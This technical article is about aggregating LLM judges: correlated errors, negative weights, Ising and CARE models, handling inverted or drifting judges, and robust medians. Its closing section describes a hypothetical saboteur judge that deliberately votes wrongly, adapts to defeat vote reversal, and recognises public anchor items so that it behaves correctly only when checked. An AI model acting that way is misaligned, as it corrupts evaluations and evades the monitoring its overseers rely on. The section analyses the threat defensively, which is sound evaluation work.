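If the errors are unrelated, c is zero, the noisy judge gets a weight of 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8. This is inverse-variance weighting, in which each judge's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) uses it to combine judges that differ in cost and noise.

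If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, c is 1.6. The noisy judge's weight is then −0.6/1.8, or −1/3, and the precise judge's weight is 4/3. The combined variance is again 0.8, compared with 1 for the precise judge alone. The two correlated judges are therefore as useful as two independent ones, but only with these weights. Inverse-variance weights would give a variance of 1.31 and equal weights 2.05, both worse than ignoring the noisy judge.

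The negative weight makes more sense if we write the combined score as

s₁ − (s₂ − s₁)/3.

Subtracting the precise judge's score s₁ from the noisy judge's score s₂ cancels the answer's true quality and leaves only the difference between their errors. The noisy judge tends to err in the same direction as the precise judge, but by more. So when the noisy judge gives the higher score, the precise judge's score is probably too high as well. If the precise judge gives an answer 6 and the noisy judge gives it 9, the best estimate is 5, below both scores.

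The noisy judge's weight turns negative once the correlation between the two judges' errors exceeds 0.5, the ratio of the precise judge's typical error to the noisy judge's. The noisy judge isn't inverted, and its weight would be +1 if it were the only judge. The negative weight depends on which judges are combined, so it would be a mistake to reuse it in another panel.

### When to clip negative weights at zero

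J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published the general version of this formula in a 1969 article on combining forecasts. For error variances σ₁² and σ₂², the weight on the second forecast is

(σ₁² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

Forecasters often clip negative weights to zero. With two judges, clipping leaves only the more precise one, so the variance is 1 whatever the correlation. The table shows what happens to the imaginary pair if an analyst sets the weights for a correlation of 0.8 and the real correlation is different.

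| Real correlation | Weights of 4/3 and −1/3 | Clipped at zero | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 1 | 0.99 |

Compared with clipping, the negative weight lowers the variance by 0.2 if the estimated correlation is right, but raises it by 0.51 if the real correlation is 0.4. It lowers the variance only if the real correlation is above about 0.69.

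The correlation could be wrong because the analyst had too few labels, or because it changed between the labelled items and the new ones. Having too few labels is a minor problem with two judges. If the errors follow a normal distribution, seven labelled items are enough for the estimated weights to do better than clipping on average. But if the same reduction in variance came from combining 30 judges, the analyst would need about 150 labelled items, because there would be 29 weights to estimate.

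More labels of the same kind don't help if the correlation between judges' errors changes from one task to another. Two judges that both favor long answers will share many errors on essays, where length varies, but perhaps few on one-line answers.

In their 2023 article *Too similar to combine?*, Peter Radchenko, Andrey Vasnev and Wendun Wang found that negative weights in forecasting tend to appear when forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate. The estimated weights are then very unstable, and clipping helps by making them steadier.

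For example, suppose two judges have error variances of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.97. The best weight on the second judge is −0.27, but it lowers the variance by only 0.5% compared with using the first judge alone. If the real correlation were 0.93, the best weight would be +0.16, and using −0.27 would raise the variance by 2.4%. A negative weight gains almost nothing with near-duplicates like these.

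Radchenko and colleagues also point out that zero is an arbitrary threshold for clipping weights. They choose the threshold from the data, which may allow slightly negative weights while ruling out very negative ones. An analyst could do the same with a panel of judges by comparing a few thresholds on held-out labels.

Setting negative weights to zero is the safer default when labels are scarce, when judges are near-duplicates, or when the new items differ from the labelled ones. A negative weight is worth keeping if the overlap in the judges' mistakes is large and has a known cause, and if the weight improves results on held-out items. After any weights are set to zero, the rest need recalculating, because the best weight for each judge depends on which others are in the panel.

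### Weighting judges like a portfolio

Judges that make the same mistakes are like shares that rise and fall together, which protect an investor less than unrelated ones. *JudgeFolio* (Wang, 2026) treats each judge as an investment. A judge's return on an item is 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the score expected from chance. JudgeFolio chooses the weights that give the panel the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Judges that err together raise the standard deviation and so lower the ratio.

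When each item has two possible verdicts, the weighted vote is right exactly when the portfolio's return is positive, because a positive return means that the judges that are right outweigh those that are wrong. A portfolio whose return is high on average and varies little will therefore usually make few errors.

Maximizing the Sharpe ratio without restricting the weights can make some of them negative, as when an investor bets against a share. If one judge is right 80% of the time and another 60%, their Sharpe ratios are 0.3/0.40 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.49 = 0.20. The weaker judge gets a negative weight if the correlation between their errors is above 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. The average correlation in Kohli's panel of nine judges was 0.39, so this could easily happen with real judges.

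Fund managers often rule out negative weights. The abstract of *JudgeFolio* doesn't specify whether its method allows them, so the paper's results aren't evidence for or against using them.

A higher Sharpe ratio also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. If the two hypothetical judges had an error correlation of 0.4, the best weights would raise the ratio from 0.750 to 0.757 without changing any decisions, because the stronger judge would still outvote the weaker one.

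When JudgeFolio has few labels, it relies on priors from earlier tasks. Its prior for correlation is the average correlation between the judges' returns. Its prior for skill uses only the part of a judge's past accuracy that agreement with the majority doesn't explain, presumably because measuring that agreement on a new task requires no labels. It gives both priors less weight as labels accumulate.

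Wang tested two versions with 30 frontier models as judges. The priors came from 197 tasks, and the tests used 35 tasks from 32 new data sources. The simpler version, JudgeFolio-1, calculates its weights directly from averages. At every label budget, both versions had a higher median Sharpe ratio than equal weights, the best single judge and the Dawid-Skene model, and these gains were statistically significant.

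With 100 labels, the full version's error rate was 11.5% lower than with equal weights, which would turn an error rate of 20% into 17.7%. The effect on model rankings was much larger. The full version's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.639 with the true ranking, compared with 0.310 for equal weights. If there are no ties, the full version put about 82% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with about 66% for equal weights.

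Accuracy weights also use labels but ignore the overlap between judges, and the comparison with them was much closer. The full version's advantage over them was significant at only 5 of the 19 label budgets, while JudgeFolio-1's was significant at 17. So most of the improvement over equal weights may come from knowing which judges are accurate, and relatively little from knowing the correlations between them.

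The priors reduced the number of labels needed when few were available. JudgeFolio-1 matched the accuracy weights obtained from 5, 10 or 20 labels with 38% to 43% fewer labels. At 20 labels, that saves about eight, which is worthwhile only for someone who already has results from many earlier tasks.

The two versions performed about equally well with up to 50 labels, and the full version was significantly better with 200 or more, as expected if correlations take many labels to estimate. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that extra judges can add information but also use up labels needed to set the weights and check that they work.

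### Including overlap in a model of the votes

For pass-or-reject verdicts, Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. An Ising model assigns each pattern of votes a probability given the true label y:

log P(votes | y) = constant + the sum of hⱼVⱼ over judges + the sum of WⱼₖVⱼVₖ over pairs of judges.

The field hⱼ describes how readily judge j passes items when the other votes are fixed. The coupling Wⱼₖ describes how strongly judges j and k tend to pass the same items. A positive coupling makes joint passes more common, and a negative one makes them rarer. If all couplings are zero, the model reduces to conditional independence.

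The log-odds that an item is good come from subtracting the formula for bad items from the formula for good ones. This leaves

constant + the sum of (hⱼ for good − hⱼ for bad) × Vⱼ + the sum of (Wⱼₖ for good − Wⱼₖ for bad) × VⱼVₖ.

If the couplings are the same for good and bad items, the last sum disappears, and the best rule is still a weighted vote even when judges share errors. The weights usually differ from those that suit independent judges. With enough labelled items, one can estimate them by logistic regression on the votes.

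If the couplings differ, the products VⱼVₖ remain and the best rule is quadratic. Agreement between two judges is then evidence beyond what each vote contributes. An extreme case is the pair of judges in the introduction that always agree on bad items and always disagree on good ones. A weighted vote cannot use this pattern, because it gives each judge's vote the same weight however the other judge voted.

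Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a panel of three judges whose couplings are the same for good and bad items. They know each judge's error rates exactly, so only the assumption of independence can cause mistakes. The table compares the weights that assume independence with the correct ones, calculated from the published parameters.

| Judge | J | Weight assuming independence | Correct weight |
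|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| 3 | −0.72 | −4.9 | −6.3 |

The second judge passes good items more often than bad ones, but its correct weight is negative because its votes are strongly linked to those of the other two. Once those votes are known, a pass from the second judge is evidence that the item is bad. So a judge with a negative weight in a fitted model isn't necessarily inverted. J shows whether it is, because J describes the judge on its own.

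When the first judge rejects an item and the other two pass it, the independence weights give a 97% probability that it is good, but the true probability is 4%. This pattern occurs on only about 0.25% of items. Over all patterns, the independence weights are right 83.8% of the time. The best rule here, which is to reverse the third judge's verdict and ignore the other two judges, is right 86.2% of the time.

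### What the separation theorem shows

The theorem in the introduction covers panels in which no judge is useful on its own. A second theorem proves that even when every judge is better than chance, assuming the judges are independent can cause a fixed share of errors, however many judges join the panel.

This example uses invented numbers that satisfy the theorem's conditions. On bad items, about 30% of the judges vote to pass. On good items, the panel forms a strong consensus. It is right on three quarters of them, where about 90% of the judges vote to pass, and wrong on the rest, where only about 10% do.

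Each judge then passes 70% of good items (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and rejects 70% of bad ones, so each has a J of 0.40. If half the items are good, the rule that assumes independence passes an item when more than half the judges do. It wrongly rejects every good item with a mistaken consensus, which is 12.5% of all items. Adding judges only increases the confidence the rule assigns to these wrong answers.

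The best rule is based on how lopsided the vote is. A pass rate near 10% or 90% means the item is good, and a pass rate near 30% means it is bad. As the number of judges grows, these three rates become easier to tell apart, so the error rate approaches zero.

Accepting an item because 90% of a panel rejected it would be strange, and would be unjustified without labelled examples of this pattern. The theorem shows what is possible when the true distribution of votes is known. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether their method for estimating that distribution has the same guarantee.

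A related result suggests that simple rules will often be good enough. If a weak hidden factor affects the judges in the same way on good and bad items, the judges' couplings are approximately equal for both. A mild shared taste for formal writing, for example, would therefore call for adjusted weights but probably not a quadratic rule.

### Ising models on real judges

The team tested both Ising models on the same six language models and three tasks where Dawid-Skene weights had brought small gains. Each Ising model learned from the votes alone, using 2,500 items for passage relevance, 3,000 for toxic comments and 1,000 for news summaries. The results are averages over 20 trials.

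| Task | Majority vote | Independent weights | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

On relevance, the most flexible model made 44% fewer errors than independent weights did. Most of the gain on relevance and toxicity came from adding couplings that were the same for both classes, so a linear rule with better weights could achieve much of the improvement. On summaries, letting the couplings differ between classes helped slightly more than adding shared couplings did.

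These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team tuned the settings by hand here too. A flexible model gains more from such tuning because it has more to adjust. With six judges, the model with independent errors has 13 unknowns, the one with shared couplings has 28, and the one with separate couplings has 43. With 30 judges, the model with separate couplings would have 931.

The team suggests starting with the independent model and adding couplings only if judges' votes remain correlated after accounting for the estimated labels. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, a blog post for Amazon by Podkopaev (2026), summarizes the aim as discounting judges with highly correlated outputs.

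An Ising model can still fail on the five-judge panel, in which three judges follow length and two follow the truth. Even with the same couplings for both classes, it can fit the panel's votes perfectly if its label represents "longer" and it includes one coupling between the two good judges. It fits slightly less well if the label represents the truth, because pairwise couplings can't exactly reproduce the effect of one feature on three judges. With unlimited data, the best fit would therefore follow length, and its labels would be right on about 40% of pairs.

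### Separating quality from shared biases

A more direct approach is to model the shared bias as a second hidden variable. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, ICML 2026) assumes that the judges' scores depend on true quality and on one or more confounders, which are features such as length that affect several judges' scores without being part of quality.

CARE starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how two judges' scores are related when all the other scores are held fixed. It splits this matrix into two parts. One has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. The other has low rank and represents a few hidden variables that affect many judges at once.

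The next step is to separate the hidden factors from one another. Correlations between pairs of judges usually aren't enough, because different mixtures of quality and length can produce the same correlations. Zhao and colleagues have two ways around this:

- CARE-SVD, for numerical scores, assumes that the factors are unrelated to each other and that their patterns of influence across the judges don't overlap. This is true, for example, if each judge follows either quality or length but not both.
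- CARE-Tensor, mainly for verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then averages the products of three scores, one from each group. These averages contain enough information to recover four kinds of item: good or bad, each with or without the confounder.

Neither calculation identifies which factor is quality, so by default CARE chooses the one with the strongest shared influence on the judges. Zhao and colleagues reason that quality should affect all judges, while biases are usually weaker or limited to some of them. CARE-Tensor then labels as good the two kinds of item that score highest on this factor.

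If the patterns of influence do overlap, CARE-SVD can subtract the confounders' patterns from the quality weights. This can give a judge a negative weight even though it responds to quality, much like the noisy judge above. In simulations, subtraction helped when the patterns overlapped and slightly hurt when they didn't. The calculation does not determine the sign of each pattern, so the rule needs a convention for choosing signs. Otherwise, it could add a bias instead of removing it.

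### Results on twelve data sets

The judges were 11 to 20 small language models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on each of six data sets with numerical scores. The headline result, a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback, is relative to a majority vote, which is an odd way to combine numerical scores. Relative to a simple average of the scores, the reduction was 9% on UltraFeedback and ranged from 5% to 33% across the six data sets.

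The other six data sets have two possible labels per item. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

| Data set | Majority vote | Average score | Dawid-Skene | MACE | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| CivilComments | 0.691 | 0.690 | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| PKU-Better | 0.701 | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.734 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
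| PKU-Safer | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.548 | 0.735 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| SHP | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.612 | 0.580 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| Summarize | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets and every older method on five. CARE-SVD fell below the majority vote on three, most severely on SHP, where it was right only 54.3% of the time. SHP consists of people's preferences between answers, and CARE-SVD assumes normally distributed scores, so it may be unsuited to that data. It could also have done badly because it mistook another factor for quality.

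The Dawid-Skene model did even worse on PKU-Better, where its accuracy was 0.551, compared with 0.701 for the majority vote. Shared errors can cause such a drop, as the five-judge example shows, but they don't fully explain this one, because MACE also assumes independent errors and scored 0.734.

The main difference between Dawid-Skene and MACE is that MACE can't represent an inverted judge. Their accuracies were nearly identical on the three data sets where neither fell below the majority vote. So Dawid-Skene plausibly did worse on PKU-Better and PKU-Safer because it reversed judges that weren't inverted, though different priors or starting points could also have caused the gap. MACE did worse than Dawid-Skene on SHP, so ruling out inversion isn't always safer.

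CARE was also less sensitive to superficial changes than the other methods. Adding emojis and formatting to answers shifted its combined scores by 0.375 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.506 for the average. Adding a fake citation shifted them by 0.233 points, compared with 0.325.

In another test, every answer was a meaningless string or stock phrase that can trick judges into passing it. The majority vote passed 67% of the answers consisting of "Thought process:", while CARE-Tensor passed none. But a method that rejected everything would also pass none, and the test had no good answers, so it measures specificity but not J.

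### Is the strongest shared factor quality?

Unlike single-factor models, CARE doesn't have to represent quality and bias with the same hidden variable. But its default rule treats the strongest factor as quality, and that factor can be a bias, so much of the original problem remains.

On the five-judge panel, the length factor would be about six times as strong as the truth factor by CARE's measure. CARE would separate the two factors but label length as quality. Its verdicts would be right about 40% of the time, about as often as Dawid-Skene's.

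The paper's theory covers easier cases. Zhao and colleagues derive a limit on how far a single-factor model can deviate from true quality, but it applies only if the confounders together are at most half as strong as quality. Another theorem shows how accurately CARE-SVD can recover the factors, but its guarantee weakens as two factors approach equal strength. The choice of factor is therefore least reliable when quality and a bias are about equally strong, and the method consistently chooses the wrong one when the bias is much stronger.

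The paper suggests an alternative rule: choose the factor that affects competent judges broadly and about equally. This would reject a quirk of one or two judges. But on the five-judge panel, length affects three judges equally and the truth affects only two, so the rule would probably choose length as well. The rule also requires knowing which judges are competent, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find out.

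Zhao and colleagues checked what CARE's confounders represent by comparing them with visible features of the text. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with length, which is consistent with CARE having isolated a bias. But they checked only the factors that CARE had already classified as confounders. Comparing the chosen quality factor with length would be more useful, because a high correlation could expose the mistake on the five-judge panel. The correlation wouldn't prove that CARE had made the mistake, since longer answers are sometimes better.

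CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six labelled sets of real data, which would be very unlikely if it had usually followed a bias. This suggests that quality is often the strongest factor, at least on these benchmarks. But an analyst with a new task and no labels can't tell whether that task is an exception.

A small set of human ratings, which Zhao and colleagues also suggest, solves this problem. On the five-judge panel, labels based on the truth factor would be right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for labels based on length. About forty human-rated items would usually be enough to identify the truth factor, and the rest of the model could then be estimated from the unlabelled votes.

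## Choosing whether to flip, drop or repair a judge

Reversing a judge's vote changes how its future verdicts are counted, but the labels used to justify the reversal only measure its past accuracy. If the judge changes in the meantime, the reversal can turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. The choice between reversing a judge and dropping it therefore depends on how likely the judge is to change, as well as on how consistently wrong it is today.

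### The break-even point

On the hypothetical panel with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 25%, reversing the third judge gives 84.5% accuracy and dropping it gives 80.0%, so reversal gains 4.5 points. If the third judge later becomes 75% accurate and nobody notices, its reversed vote will be right only 25% of the time. The panel's accuracy then falls to 65.5%, which is 14.5 points worse than dropping the judge. If q is the probability that the judge has changed, reversal pays when

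4.5 × (1 − q) > 14.5 × q,

which means q must be below 4.5/19, or about 24%.

We can also read q as a share of items. Suppose a team reverses the judge on 10,000 items, and the judge changes unnoticed before the last 500. Compared with dropping the judge, reversing it prevents about 428 errors on the first 9,500 items and causes about 73 on the rest. A team can still gain from reversing a judge it expects to change eventually, as long as the team notices the change quickly.

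The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies of the third judge, assuming that a change turns an accuracy of p into 1 − p.

| Third judge's accuracy | Gain from reversing instead of dropping | Loss if the judge changes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2 points | 20.2 points | 34% |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 16.4 points | 28% |
| 25% | 4.5 points | 14.5 points | 24% |
| 30% | 2.6 points | 12.6 points | 17% |
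| 35% | 0.7 points | 10.7 points | 6% |

A slightly inverted judge is rarely worth reversing on this panel, because the gain is tiny and the possible loss is still large.

The break-even probability also depends on the other judges. On the introduction's panel of two 80% judges and one 30% judge, it is 50%, because reversing the 30% judge gains 6.4 points but would lose 6.4 if that judge changed. The 30% judge only breaks ties between equally good judges on that panel. On the 80/70 panel, its reversed vote can join the weaker judge's and overrule the stronger judge, so a mistake loses more points.

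Real changes in a judge are often partial. On the 80/70 panel, accuracy is 56% plus 38% times the third judge's accuracy, so only the average of that judge's accuracy matters. The 37% threshold for reversing its votes therefore applies to its expected accuracy on future items, averaged over the chances that it changes fully, partly or not at all.

### What can change the sign

The most obvious risk is a new model version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2) scored the same research proposals from SoundnessBench. It measured how well each version distinguished clean proposals from flawed ones by the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

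The gap grew from 1.88 to 3.17 for Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 for Gemma, but shrank from 0.73 to 0.24 for Mistral. The updated Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. None of the three updates inverted a judge's scores.

The closest thing to a sign change came from a separate test in which the models listed defects without giving a score. The old Mistral listed more defects in clean proposals than in flawed ones (a gap of −0.27), and the new one did the opposite (0.55). With only 12 proposals of each kind, both gaps could be due to chance. But anyone who had reversed the old version's defect counts would have needed to stop after the update.

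A new prompt can also change how reliable a judge's verdicts are, as it did for Claude Opus 5 in *TASTE* and GPT-5.4 in *SoundnessBench*. A new mix of tasks can do the same, since Skywork was excellent on safety prompts and poor on maths when the wrong answer looked better. Changing the generator, the model that writes the answers, changed the reliability of one of Fiedler's judges.

If a judge looks inverted because the code swaps "A" and "B", reversing its vote works until someone fixes the code. Unless they also remove the reversal, the panel will then count a good judge's votes backwards.

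### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | When it fits | Evidence needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse every vote | The judge is inverted on all the main kinds of item, for a reason likely to last | Enough labels to establish a negative J overall and on large slices, plus regular checks | The judge changes and nobody notices |
| Let the weight depend on the item | The judge is good on some items and inverted on others | Labels for each kind of item | Too few labels per slice |
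| Set the weight to zero | The sign is uncertain or unstable | Evidence that the panel does no worse without the judge | Losing useful information |
| Correct the prompt or rubric | The judge misunderstands the task | Old and new verdicts on the same labelled items, then a test on new ones | Swapping one kind of error for another |
| Retrain the judge | A reward model or specialised judge has a known bias | Many training labels where the bias misleads, and a separate test set | New errors elsewhere |

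Fixing faults in the code still comes first, because the judge then no longer needs reversing. Repairing a judge can also make it more accurate than reversing it would. A judge that is right 25% of the time is at most 75% accurate when reversed, but a better prompt might make it 80% accurate, which would raise the hypothetical panel's accuracy to 86.4%.

Prompt repairs need testing, because even a small rewording can change a judge's scores. When Zhang and Yang reworded the new Mistral's prompt without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, though that was still at least 42% below the old version's. A good test is to run both prompts on the same labelled items and count only the verdicts that changed. If 30 verdicts change, 22 for the better and 8 for the worse, a split that uneven would occur by luck about 2% of the time.

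Replacing a weak judge may be simpler than repairing it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Taking the majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B, instead of a single vote, raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A judge needs a new weight after it is re-prompted, retrained or replaced, and adjusting the old weight is unlikely to be enough. Zhang and Yang tried to convert old scores into new ones with a linear formula, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed for Qwen and Gemma.

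### Weights that depend on the item

The hypothetical judge that was inverted only on long answers is right on 90% of short answers and 35% of long ones. Its overall accuracy of 62.5% gives it a single log-odds weight of 0.51. Weighted separately by answer length, it would get 2.20 on short answers and −0.62 on long ones. Reversing only its verdicts on long answers would raise the judge's accuracy to 77.5%.

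Logistic regression can fit such weights directly. If z is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, the log-odds that an item is good become

b + (w₁ + v₁z)x₁ + (w₂ + v₂z)x₂ + … + (wₘ + vₘz)xₘ,

where xᵢ is judge i's vote, wᵢ is its weight on short answers and vᵢ is the change in that weight on long ones. This doubles the number of weights to estimate.

The feature must also be visible before anyone knows the right answer, as length is. Many *RM-Bench* models scored below 50% when the wrong answer was better styled, but that category can't serve as the feature, because an analyst can see which answer has the richer style but not whether it is wrong.

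In *RM-Bench*, Skywork chose the richer answer 89.0% of the time when that answer was right and 53.4% of the time when it was wrong. If both cases are equally common, Skywork is right 62% of the time when it picks the richer answer and 81% when it picks the plainer one. Both figures are above 50%, so these averages show no group of votes to reverse, but Skywork's votes for plainer answers should count for more.

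Existing methods mostly use item-dependent weights to reduce a judge's influence. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained models predict how reliable each judge will be on a particular item. The method keeps the judges with the highest predicted scores and weights each one by its share of the total of those scores. If the predicted scores are never negative, the method can drop a judge on some items but can't flip its verdict.

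For pairwise comparisons, *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates without labels how noisy each judge's preference probabilities are. One version makes a separate estimate for each quality the judges assess, so a judge could count for more on fluency than on factual accuracy. But the estimate measures noise, so it doesn't test whether a judge's preferences are inverted.

### Keeping the decision current

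*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes checking whether a judge has changed by regularly having it rescore anchor items, a fixed set of items with human ratings. Because the items and ratings stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the results beyond chance.

Checking a judge repeatedly creates false alarms if the test isn't designed for it. Li reran an ordinary 5% significance test after every observation, and it raised an alarm in 75% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the bets make no money on average, so an alarm set to go off when the starting stake has grown 20-fold has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however often the judge is checked.

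Li tested this on a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one repeat score for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulations on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one repeat score for every 20 items, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 simulations on either data set.

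Li's test tracks the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings, so it could miss a sign change. Suppose half the anchors are good and a judge goes from 25% to 75% accuracy on both good and bad anchors. It passes half the anchors before and after the change, so the average difference stays at zero. A team that reverses a judge should track how many anchors the judge gets right.

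A team needs few anchors to detect a large change in the accuracy of a judge whose verdicts it reverses. On 20 anchors, a judge with 25% accuracy gets about 5 right, and one with 75% accuracy gets about 15 right. If the team stops reversing whenever the judge gets at least 11 right, one check will detect a change from 25% to 75% accuracy 98.6% of the time and raise a false alarm 0.4% of the time if accuracy is still 25%. A false alarm does little harm if the team responds by setting the judge's weight to zero while it collects more labels.

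When the team knows that it is about to replace a judge, it can run a larger check first. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls on labelled items, with a different response to each kind of problem:

- If more than half the scores are identical, or the gap between clean and flawed items is below 0.30 standard deviations, don't use the new judge.
- If the new judge ranks items differently from the old one, by more than either judge varies between runs, score the items again or keep the old judge.
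- If only the general level of the scores has moved, recalibrate them.

An inverted judge has a negative gap, so it would fail the gap check and the rule would keep it off the panel. Deciding whether to reverse it would take a separate test. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so other teams should treat them as starting points.

Detecting a new task mix or generator requires fresh labels, because fixed anchors don't change when the incoming items do. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people check about 300 recently generated explanations every week, with extra weight on newer parts of the catalogue. If quality slips, the team revises the judge's rubric, reviews the new version by hand before using it, and keeps the old one in case it needs to revert to it.

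### Limiting a bad judge's influence

The opposite approach is to limit the damage bad judges can do without trying to learn from them. RoPoLL (Acharya et al., June 2026) does this for numerical scores by replacing the average of the judges' scores with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. If each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. If each judge rates several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, the method treats each judge's ratings as the coordinates of one point and measures the distances between points.

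The calculation starts from the average of the judges, weights each judge by 1 divided by its distance from that average, and takes the weighted average. It repeats this from the new average until the result settles. A judge far from the others loses influence on that item, and nobody has to know in advance which judge is bad.

The geometric median can tolerate corruption in just under half the panel, which means one judge out of three or six out of thirteen. If a share 1 − α of the judges score within a distance r of the truth, with α below one half, the geometric median is within

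r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the truth, wherever the other judges' scores are. With one bad judge in three, this is 1.15r. With 45% bad judges it is 1.74r, and the limit grows without bound as α approaches one half.

Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 open-weight judges, from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and four three-judge committees drawn from them. They replaced up to half of the individual scores with bad ones, choosing at random which judge's score to replace on each item. The results depended heavily on the kind of corruption:

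- When they set each rating to the minimum or maximum at random, corrupting 30% of scores, the geometric median's typical error on one committee was 1.18 points, compared with about 1.45 for the average.
- When they used wild scores far outside the scale, the average's error reached 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2. Both are useless on a scale from 0 to 4, and software that rejects impossible scores would have removed most of the problem.
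- When they used zeros or inverted scores, the two methods stayed within 0.3 points of each other on the one committee for which they report this comparison.

Without added corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, and usually about 1% higher. Acharya and colleagues therefore recommend the geometric median as the default.

The inverted condition provides little evidence about judges that consistently invert their scores. The researchers subtracted the true score from the top of the scale, so a true 4 became a 0. They spread these inverted scores randomly across the committee, so no judge was consistently inverted and there was no pattern to learn.

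A hypothetical panel shows how much accuracy the median loses when one judge's scores are reversed. Three judges score answers from 0 to 10, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Two give the true score plus their error, but the third gives 10 minus the true score, plus its error. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error on an answer that deserves an 8, before and after the third judge starts scoring like the other two.

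| Method | Third judge inverted | Third judge now normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 2.08 | 0.58 |
| Median of all three | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Drop the third judge | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reverse the third judge, then average | 0.58 | 2.08 |

The median never does very badly, and it is the safest choice if nobody knows which judge might be inverted. But if someone has used labels to identify the inverted judge, dropping that judge works better than the median while it remains inverted and only slightly worse after it recovers.

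For pass-or-reject verdicts, the median of three votes is the majority, so RoPoLL would offer no more protection than an ordinary vote. It would be right 65.5% of the time on the 80/70/25 panel.

Shared errors are also a problem for the theory. Its main guarantee assumes that judges are conditionally independent, but one judge scoring close to the truth had a correlation of about 0.5 with another doing so. By this measure, three judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Acharya and colleagues extend their theorem to correlated judges, but for a panel equivalent to 1.5 independent judges, its lower bound on the probability of success is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The case for small panels therefore rests on the experiments.

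A robust rule also can't help when most of the judges share the same error. In the five-judge example where three judges follow length, the median would reflect those three judges' scores, and the two good judges would look like outliers.

### Judges that err on purpose

The analysis so far assumes that a judge's errors don't depend on how the panel counts its votes. That assumption could fail if someone has tampered with a judge or trained it to favour a particular model's outputs. If such a judge can detect that the panel reverses its votes, it can vote correctly so that the reversal produces wrong answers.

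Suppose a saboteur that always knows the right answer joins two judges that are right 80% and 70% of the time. If the panel counts the saboteur's vote normally, the saboteur votes for the wrong answer, and the majority is right only when both other judges are, which is 56% of the time. If the panel reverses the saboteur's vote, the saboteur votes for the right answer, so its reversed vote is wrong and the result is again 56%. If the panel flips a coin to decide whether to reverse each of the saboteur's votes, those votes carry no information and the majority is right 75% of the time. Ignoring the saboteur and following the 80% judge gives 80%. The saboteur's past accuracy doesn't help the panel choose, because the saboteur can change how it votes as soon as the panel changes its weight.

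A more careful saboteur could look inverted even though reversing its votes wouldn't help the panel. It might vote wrongly when it predicts that the other two judges will agree, and correctly on nine tenths of the items where it predicts they will disagree. If its predictions are right, it would be 34% accurate, low enough to qualify for reversal under the break-even calculation. But the panel would be right only 60% of the time after the reversal, because the third vote matters only when the other two disagree, and the reversed vote would usually be wrong on those items. Using labels to compare the panel's final decisions with and without the reversal is therefore safer than testing the judge alone.

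Fixed anchors are vulnerable too, because a judge that recognises them can behave as expected on them and differently on other items. A judge could realistically recognise anchors that are public. In Zhang and Yang's tests, Qwen 3.6 could identify the papers behind 29% of the proposals, up from 12% for Qwen 3.5.

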